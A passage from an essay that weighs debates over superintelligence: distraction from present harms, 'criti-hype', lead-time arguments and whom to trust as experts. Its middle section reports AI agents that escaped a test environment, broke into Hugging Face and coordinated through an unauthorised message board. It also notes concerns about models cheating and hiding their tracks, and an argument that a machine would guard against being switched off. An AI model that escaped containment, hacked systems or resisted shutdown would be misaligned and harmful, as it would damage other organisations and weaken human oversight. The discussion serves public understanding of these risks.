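The drop of 0.42 in the last row is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur when the study was repeated in June. The published June effect and its unadjusted P value imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely. In the June study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

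*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist website LessWrong, treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because a rating scale lets people worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, and five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

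Campaigners have had trouble holding the public's attention with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organisations and a campaign agency, conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They cite evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a warning about superintelligence is unlikely to distract people from those subjects, although a campaign that spends its whole budget on such warnings may miss a chance to raise them.

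### Budgets and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. A survey of the public cannot show how a foundation divides its grants or what a legislator puts on the agenda. People can add a worry without dropping another, but a committee with ten hours for hearings has less time for other subjects when it adds a new one. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

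Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that institutions had been distracted and found few. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, in which Grunewald reports that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding.

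This evidence is weaker than it looks. If funding for AI ethics grew by 10 percent while talk of extinction spread, it might have grown by 30 percent without that talk. A better test would compare similar funders or legislatures that took up existential risk at different times. Attention to existential risk probably did displace other topics in at least one case, the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised that risk and had a limited number of sessions. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

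The change in philanthropic giving that Thorstad describes is better evidence that money moves between causes, though by his account much of the money came from areas such as global health. That supports a broader complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that people harmed by today's AI systems lost out.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. A researcher worried about biased AI might spend months removing prejudice from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that time wasted. But much work serves both purposes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make other existential risks worse through their political and social effects. If so, reducing present harm also protects the long-term future. Security research is an example in 2026, because a program that breaks into other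 organisations' computers does harm now and is also what people who fear a loss of control want to prevent.

### Which harms deserve more

Premise 3 is partly a judgement about how to weigh present harm against possible future harm. A House of Lords committee thought that policymakers should not let exaggerated fears about threats to human existence distract them from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but it also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that people in rich countries mostly decide which danger comes first. It cites Kenya, where organised misinformation did damage before large language models existed.

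The people who suffer a harm often don't set research priorities, which is a good reason to suspect that the profession gives present harms too little weight. This doesn't show that the right amount of work on superintelligence is zero. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His reply works for a profession, whose members can divide the labour, but an individual researcher still has to choose what to work on.

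### Who gains from the talk

The second objection is that talk about superintelligence is a kind of advertising. Richard Seymour makes this argument in full in an essay for Jacobin, which Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises. He uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds the hype about its target. On this view, when employees of Anthropic or OpenAI warn that their systems might become uncontrollable, they also tell investors that the company makes something extraordinary.

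Seymour thinks the warnings also serve the companies in other ways. A company can use the danger to argue that it has to keep building, and go faster, because less careful competitors would go on without it. And if people talk about a machine that rebels, they may forget to ask who built it, who profits and who suffers the damage. He extends the complaint to claims of scientific success. OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but Seymour says they built on results by two mathematicians, the work had not been peer reviewed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still considered the problem open.

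It is hard to show that the warnings caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT, which would have excited investors even without talk of extinction. They note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks, which would make little sense if the company wanted to publicize those risks.

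Warnings can also be bad for business. Later in 2026, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Seymour expects such warnings to lead regulators away from the companies, so her response does not fit his account well, although one legislator's demand is not a law. Wang also urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, so a warning does not have to present the technology as unstoppable.

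Some people profit from playing down superintelligence. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity "made up". Nick Clegg argued for concentrating on AI's current problems while he was a senior executive at Meta. If alarm, optimism and dismissal all count as evidence of commercial interest, then commercial interest can explain anything an executive might say and doesn't help anyone decide which executive is right.

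A person's motive affects how far to trust their word. An executive who would announce the singularity whether or not it had arrived gives listeners no reason to believe it has. But a motive does not refute a claim that others can check, and some people make these claims with no product to sell, or against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly so that he could criticise it freely, and Good was writing in 1965, long before anyone could sell shares in an AI laboratory. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan attributes the fear of AI mainly to science fiction and ranks the risk with that of an alien landing. Science fiction may explain why many people find the idea vivid, but that doesn't show the idea is false.

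The objection also gives computer scientists one reason to engage. If the loudest speakers have a stake in the claims, the public needs to hear from people who understand computers and don't have that stake. If computer scientists stay silent to avoid adding to the hype, they leave the subject to the companies.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In July 2026, some academics had to decide whether to respond to this kind of hype. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a podcast released four days later, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be hugely positive for the world. Musk made the same claim on X.

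Altman described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, and he had written a year earlier that the takeoff had already started. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that on this gradual version, any new ability can count as another sign that the singularity has come. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain always equals its present size, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are at one.

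In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity" and argued that AI had met none of the usual definitions. People can still switch the systems off, have not merged with machines, and can still see some way into the future. Good's definition requires a machine far beyond any human, but by Marcus's count current AI could do at most two of the ten expert tasks he had drawn up with Brundage. He added that some companies that had boasted AI would let them employ fewer people were quietly rehiring.

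Riemer and Peter, two business-school academics at the University of Sydney, argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) that today's models lack both features of Vinge's singularity, recursive self-improvement and more-than-human intelligence. They explain that a language model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Like Bundy, Riemer and Peter deny that intelligence is a single scale. They think people fall for "anthropomorphic seduction", in which fluent language makes them imagine a mind.

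Riemer and Peter's point about fixed parameters corrects a common misunderstanding, but it does not rebut Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better successor and need not change itself. They acknowledge that models already help produce training data and code, but reply that people still start every round of improvement. That is a good reason to deny that the singularity has arrived, but it is weak evidence of how long people will remain necessary.

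Other critics focused on Altman's motives. Crowcroft said that Altman and Musk were talking nonsense to sustain the hype. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, the computer scientist Andreas Dengel observed that Altman's words shape expectations and attract investment, especially before a planned stock market listing. Dengel then gave technical reasons for his doubts, which readers can check without knowing about Altman's finances. One is the weakness at continual learning that Naam also mentions.

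### Two readings of the break-ins

The critics also tried to change how people described the break-ins. Crowcroft told Live Science that the break-ins showed incompetence at both companies. He and his colleagues had built a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind two firewalls, and the country's financial regulator has for years run trading algorithms in a safe enclosure. Marcus called the break-in "a drill" because a human at OpenAI had launched the test and the company's ordinary safeguards were not in place. Riemer and Peter described a gross failure of security governance and objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts blame from the engineers to the technology.

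On the opposing reading, bad isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. In his interview with Kaplan, Yascha Mounk describes the worry that AI systems often cheat, behave in ways their makers did not intend and can cover their tracks, and that in this case many agents coordinated with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, reports that Hugging Face said autonomous attack tools were "no longer theoretical".

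METR wants outside investigators to look for causes in how companies train their models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents deceived anyone, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

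The two readings are compatible, since OpenAI may have isolated its models badly and also trained them to pursue a test score by means it did not want. But they call for different remedies. If poor isolation was the whole problem, better firewalls will solve it. If training contributed, similar behaviour should also appear in agents that are given internet access, as many customers want, and a firewall cannot help there. Later reports give some support to the second possibility. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These incidents vary widely, though, and their count is hard to interpret without the number of runs. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July, it found three break-ins, or about one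 in 47,000.

Whether a language model has intentions matters less than Seymour suggests. He argues that it has none, and that the agents therefore only did what their makers had set them up to do. But a program without intentions can still do something its makers neither asked for nor expected, and they need to know whether it will do so again. The makers remain responsible even if the program does have goals, because they trained it and chose where to run it.

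Swoboda and colleagues discuss a general argument, similar to the critics' reading, that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society should deal with those failings and need not spend much on superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The break-ins illustrate this, because an engineer who has considered how a capable program might try to leave its test environment is more likely to notice a gap in it.

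### Correcting hype or spreading it

Each of these replies repeated Altman's claim, and some readers no doubt first heard of the singularity from a person who denied it. But the claim would have spread anyway, and the sceptics could only affect whether some of the people who heard it also heard an answer. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported it on 27 July without quoting any scientist who disagreed. Fortune covered it the same day and included Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, who said the models had been pursuing a task people gave them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

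Nobody seems to have measured whether those readers were better informed afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines raise people's estimates of what AI can do, but they did not test headlines that included a rebuttal. The replies varied in quality. Marcus compared the claim with stated definitions, and Crowcroft named safeguards that other institutions use, so readers could check what they said. Crowcroft also suggested that the companies were deliberately confusing the singularity with uploading minds to computers, but this is a guess about their motives, and he gave Live Science no evidence for it.

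A reply can also reassure people too much. Someone who reads that the break-in happened only because an enclosure was badly built may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, although the critics did not say so. Riemer and Peter called for guardrails and better governance. Marcus found the idea that the singularity had arrived laughable, but warned in the same post that superintelligence could one day escape human control unless people radically improve AI safety.

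## Whether it is too early to worry

The usual argument for starting work on AI safety early is that a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm, nobody knows how long it would take to make one safe, and people who wait until one is close to being built may not have enough time.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, that the danger of superintelligent AI comes from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that engineers give it. People cannot list everything they care about, so a very capable machine could sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell spends most of the article on reasons his colleagues had given for not worrying, several of which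 are also reasons not to engage with claims about superintelligence.

### Russell's replies to his colleagues

If superintelligence is impossible, nobody needs to prepare for it. The first report of the hundred-year study that Horvitz started said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably impossible. The case for this view is that researchers have often mistaken success on a narrow task for progress towards general intelligence, and that no one has yet shown that engineers can reproduce everything a brain does. Russell replied that the report offered no argument, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that his colleagues were uniting to defend themselves against outsiders.

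A critic can reply that this guess about motives does not show that the people in question were wrong, and that a machine may be possible even if no one is close to building it. Russell's answer refutes the claim that researchers can ignore the subject forever, but it is not a reason to take it up this year.

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared the worry to one about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". People who live on Mars will understand its problems far better than we do, so it seems sensible to leave the problems to them. Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. He also thought that, because companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without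 considering what people will breathe there.

An asteroid would be easier to prepare for than superintelligence, because astronomers could calculate its date and size, and engineers would know roughly what to do about it. AI researchers have no such date, and Aaronson complained in 2008 that they did not know what to do either. Russell thinks he knows where to start. Scott Alexander's review of *Human Compatible* explains Russell's proposal, in which a machine treats people's commands as evidence of what they want instead of as its final goal. If its owner asks for paperclips and then rushes to switch it off, the machine concludes that it was doing something she did not want, and lets her.

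Alexander also gives the example of a person who values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine could not learn this pattern without considering it, but if it considered every possible pattern, it would learn almost nothing it could apply to the next day. People could work on this research problem in 2019, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive.

Other sceptics expect people to have time to intervene later. Swoboda and colleagues set out the best version of their case. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy and let it access dangerous weapons. They could stop at any of these points, or switch the machine off. Russell answered that a machine will fail at almost any objective if someone switches it off, so a superintelligent one would have taken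 precautions.

Swoboda and colleagues agree, and put more hope in stopping development before anyone builds such a machine. But developers would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause campaigners requested in 2023. Russell said in February 2026 that the heads of the main AI companies each want to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026).

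Russell's answer about the off switch applies only to machines that can outwit their makers. Weaker systems will come first, and people can practise controlling those. But somebody has to design the controls and decide which warning signs should stop a project, so even someone who trusts that people can intervene later has a reason to want some preparation now.

Pinker argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will remove the serious risks from AI. Engineers have made many technologies safer by fixing faults as they appear, without any theory of human extinction. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg had accused people who warn about AI of forgetting its benefits, and Russell answered them with the example of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, countries built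 far fewer reactors. From 1991 to 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl, so poor safety also deprived people of many of nuclear power's benefits.

However, public fear also helped to close reactors, and a critic could take the same history as a warning against alarm. Pinker's argument relies on engineers fixing faults as they appear, so it is weakest for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

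Russell's chapter on these disputes ends with a joke that sceptics and believers differ only in emphasis. Both want a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wants panic or a ban on AI research. That was a fair description of many researchers in 2019, but it fits less well in 2026, when some politicians and campaigners want a ban.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell had earlier used a story from physics in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave an address in Leicester in which, according to Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, by the usual account, the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing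 two neutrons that split two more atoms, and so on. The story suggests that if the world's leading expert could be so wrong, AI researchers should not be confident that superintelligence is far away.

*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends Rutherford's statement in its context. He was right that the experiments he was discussing, which fired protons at atoms, would use more energy than they released. His mistake was to generalize from that method to every other. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent.

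Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The blog post cites the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford saw that neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared people would unlock this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford reassured the public while privately worried, and his statement is weak evidence of how well experts predict. But Jenkin is inferring a motive, which historians cannot easily check.

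The historian Alex Wellerstein asked in the title of a 2014 post whether Szilard was a visionary or a crank, and the patent Szilard filed in 1934 gives some support to both views. He had the right general idea, a chain reaction carried by particles without electric charge. But his main example had beryllium and carbon exchanging neutrons, some of them bound in pairs that nobody had shown to exist, and he knew of no element that would work. A physicist who read the patent in 1934 could reasonably have ignored it. Chemists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, only at the end of 1938. By the time Szilard heard the news, he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and he saw at once what it meant.

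Szilard's early start brought him only modest influence. Katja Grace studied his case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. (AI Impacts adds that the British War Office had accepted it by 1936.) He then persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases and several governments started weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed the German project a little, but the project fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but it does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

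One example is enough to show that a leading expert's dismissal doesn't settle the matter, but not how often such dismissals are wrong. If, hypothetically, leading scientists dismissed 100 proposed technologies and were right about 95 of them, people would still tell stories about the other five. Ord (2022), in a study of the atomic bomb's development, recommends using that history for hints and not as a map.

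The most useful hint is about timing. A physicist who waited for proof that a bomb was feasible would have asked colleagues for secrecy only after the important results were in print. Szilard thought about the possibility early, so he could ask sooner, though he could not control what happened.

### The double helix and the missing breakthrough

Vardi gave the best short statement of the opposite view when he compared Bostrom's talk to worrying about abuse as soon as someone discovered the structure of DNA. In 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick made that discovery, biologists could not edit genes and had little idea how anyone would. Rules written then would probably have addressed the wrong dangers and might have delayed useful medicine.

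Conitzer called this an excellent point, but he thought it also gave a reason for concern, because unexpected progress will also bring dangers that nobody has yet noticed. His reply supports having some people watch for such dangers and being slow to commit to a single scenario, but it does not defend any particular fear against the objection.

Biologists did later meet to agree on precautions, at Asilomar in 1975, soon after they had learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Two decades of research had shown them which experiments to worry about, and waiting had done no harm because nobody could make anything dangerous from the structure of DNA alone. So the comparison depends on whether AI is closer to biology in 1953 or in 1975. In 2016 Vardi could reasonably say 1953, but that is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers.

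In a 2017 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, Martin Smith gave a reason to think AGI might arrive with little warning. He accepted several points made by Bundy and by Dubhashi and Lappin, but thought computer science might be a single conceptual breakthrough away from AGI. He argued that once researchers understood how general intelligence is organised, they could quickly apply the computing power, sensors and algorithms they already had. Because nobody knew whether this would happen tomorrow or in ten years, he considered it "not premature" to study the consequences.

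Smith gave no evidence that only one breakthrough was missing, and what looks like one step may turn out to be many. Since 2017, AI has advanced through larger models and a series of improvements, which has given people more warning than he feared. But his conclusion requires only the weaker premise that the time between a clear warning and the arrival of superintelligence could be too short to prepare.

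### Working out when to start

Suppose preparation takes *L* years and *F*(*t*) is the probability that superintelligence arrives within *t* years. If people start after waiting *w* years, they finish in year *w* + *L*, and the chance that superintelligence arrives first is *F*(*w* + *L*). If *r* is the largest chance of being unprepared that they will accept, they can wait only while

*F*(*w* + *L*) ≤ *r*.

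In an example with invented numbers, preparation takes 15 years, and people will accept a 5 percent chance of being unprepared. Two forecasters both think superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years, but they disagree about how that chance is spread over those years.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 5% | below 1% |
| Chance within 15 years | 10% | 1% |
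| Chance within 30 years | 35% | 5% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 50% |
| Latest date to start | 5 years ago | 15 years from now |

The two forecasters have the same median, but A thinks people are already late and B thinks they can wait 15 years. Someone who plans to finish preparing on the median date, 25 years away, accepts a 50 percent chance of being too late. So a poll like Etzioni's, in which most researchers put superintelligence more than 25 years away, does not show that preparation can wait. The early part of the forecast matters most, and forecasters have the least evidence about it.

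Higher stakes justify a lower *r*. If B will accept only a 1 percent chance of being unprepared for a catastrophe, she should start now as well.

The formula treats *L* as fixed, though later researchers may work faster because they know more. If waiting five years cuts the work from 15 years to 8, people who wait finish in year 13, two years before those who start immediately. This is a numerical version of Aaronson's 2008 position. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if each year of delay saves more than a year of work. That may happen when the missing knowledge comes from ordinary AI research, as it did when language models gave alignment researchers something to experiment on, but it will not happen if only early safety research would produce that knowledge.

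### Tiny probabilities

As *r* gets close to zero, the formula implies that people should start preparing today for every disaster anyone can imagine. Critics of the argument from high stakes see this as its main weakness. If someone claims that a disaster would prevent 10^16 future lives, and a listener gives the claim a one-in-a-trillion chance, the expected loss is still 10,000 lives. The claimant can always name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who has no weapon and instead promises his victim an enormous reward.

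Nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. Reasoning from such a chance also supports contradictory actions, because someone could assign the same chance to the claim that preparing for the disaster will cause it. Dubhashi and Lappin's complaint about "mere logical possibility" applies fully to bets on chances this small.

The case for superintelligence research does not have to take that form, because most people who make it think the probability is much higher. The physicists who considered Szilard's idea argued about what counts as a small probability. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and said 10 percent when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote.

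With probabilities of that size, the argument does not depend on counting future generations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 10 percent chance that it would then kill everyone unless people did more to prevent it. The combined risk is 1 percent, or 80 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Even if the risk were a tenth of that, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths.

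These probabilities are judgements, but evidence can change them. The findings that AI now does part of AI research should raise them somewhat, and a long stall in AI progress would lower them. No observation would change the listener's estimate of the one-in-a-trillion disaster in the same way.

Estimates of how much any action would reduce the risk are harder to defend. If 1,000 researchers together removed a hundredth of the 1 percent risk, each would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about one in ten million. The small size of that effect is not in itself a reason to do nothing, since an engineer who inspects aircraft parts also makes a tiny difference to any one flight. But airlines have records showing that inspections prevent crashes, whereas nobody has measured how much alignment research reduces the risk from superintelligence, or shown that a particular law would reduce it rather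 than increase it. The stakes therefore give computer scientists a good reason to judge the claims and study the problem, but a weaker reason to support any specific and costly remedy.

### AI as normal technology

The strongest current alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which can transform society but do so over decades while people remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as their median outcome and do not claim to be certain.

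"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes better AI methods from the products built on them and from how people use those products. Methods can improve quickly while use grows slowly. One study found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing itself, mastered chess in hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people.

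Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people gain power by using tools, including AI. They therefore compare an AI system with people who have AI to help them, not with unaided people. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. (They do not think a small donation to charity is a good test of the second prediction, since people often give willingly.)

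If they are right, much of ordinary computer science is already preparation. They list auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification) and the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. They answer the lead-time argument directly: they see no need to plan for a more distant future, because they believe change will be slow enough for people to see the next stage coming, and that people will understand it better when they do. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society, but could not have predicted computers.

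The follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) applies this view to policy. It favours resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restrictions on who may have powerful AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was possible partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and according to the essay, models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. It recommends instead paying experts to find security flaws, helping hospitals and schools test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience is also useful whether or not superintelligence is coming, whereas strict controls designed for a superintelligence could do lasting damage to freedom and research if AI turns out to be normal.

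They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They also concede that early internet attacks did great damage before defences improved, and that the American government has so far done little to build resilience. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

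The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, disputes six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that adoption will be slow and that people can control AI without aligning it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier ones. But its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

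The argument from slow adoption is strong for jobs and hospitals but weaker for what happens inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. In July 2026, two months after their follow-up essay, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. An AI system that speeds up AI research also needs to be adopted by only one organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better access controls, which they recommend, would have prevented the break-in, and that automation inside the companies has so far grown gradually, as they predicted.

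Some people who take fast change seriously also favour general preparation. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 policy proposal, assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what it will be like. It calls on governments to build the capacity to respond to many scenarios, because delay is also risky. Narayanan and Kapoor would also support much of that work. The lead-time argument applies most clearly to the work that resilience leaves out, such as Russell's attempt to design machines that accept being switched off. That work can probably wait if people with ordinary AI tools can always keep up with the most capable systems. If they cannot, resilience measures such as better hospital security will not replace it, and nobody knows how many years it would take.

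## Whether computer scientists are the right experts to ask

Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but governments and journalists want an answer and usually ask AI researchers. In May 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had called on the world to act, and he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. But AI researchers were deeply divided on the subject, so he had deferred to only some of them.

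### What the training covers

Computer scientists learn to design programs, prove things about them and find out why they fail, which prepares them well to judge what present AI systems can do. An AI researcher can check whether the answers to a test were in a model's training data, or whether a demonstration needed more human help than the audience realised, but she still needs a lawyer to judge a contract the model drafted.

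How fast AI improves is partly a question for economists. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggests that research productivity in general halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep progress steady. An AI researcher knows how her own experiments have gone, but she has probably never studied how more effort affects the progress of a whole field.

AI's effects on jobs depend on what firms buy, what customers accept and what the law allows, and a computer science degree covers none of these. It has even less to do with social consequences. A computer scientist can show that a chatbot writes persuasive messages, but a political scientist knows more about whether such messages change elections. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive requires some knowledge of all these subjects, as well as skill at forecasting, which computer scientists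 don't usually practise.

### The case against deferring to AI experts

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that policymakers rely too much on AI experts when they ask whether AGI will transform society. Both work in Georgetown University's government department.

1. Anyone who predicts whether AGI will transform society has to assume answers to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how people would know, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall.
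2. Technical knowledge of AI does not settle these questions.
3. So being an expert on AI is not enough to make someone an expert on its long-term future.
4. Governments should therefore also listen to historians, philosophers and political theorists.

A long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis illustrates premise 2. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially, while Modis thinks it follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. They can't settle this by looking at the data, much of which Modis supplied, because the two theories fit about equally well until the curve gets fairly close to its ceiling. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up, so it is still 99 percent of the exponential rate at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 90 percent at 10 percent.

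Premise 2 is weaker for AI research, because METR and others have begun to measure whether it is speeding up. Fisher and Severini say that science cannot prove the answers to their questions, but evidence can favour one answer without proving it. The question about machine intelligence also matters less than they suggest, because a machine that did research better than people would transform society even if Searle were right that it understood nothing. Their argument is strongest for predictions many decades ahead, which nobody has a tested method for making.

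They place a heavy burden of proof on people who expect a transformation. But they also say that every position has to answer the same three questions, so a computer scientist who is confident that AGI will never matter has a burden of proof too.

Asking more kinds of experts does not guarantee better forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but US use has since passed 90 percent. Historians and philosophers can point out assumptions that engineers have not noticed, but they have no better record at predicting technology.

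*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a broader panel of 272 experts that included policy advisers and governance specialists. Only 4 percent of those who named an employer worked at a frontier AI company. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but "catastrophe" included any loss above $100 billion. The panel covered more disciplines than a survey of computer scientists would, but nearly all of its members had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so it left out most people who think the subject isn't worth their time.

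Fisher and Severini also point out that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If enough companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. Unlike astronomers predicting an eclipse, AI researchers can therefore affect when AGI arrives by making predictions about it.

### Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell

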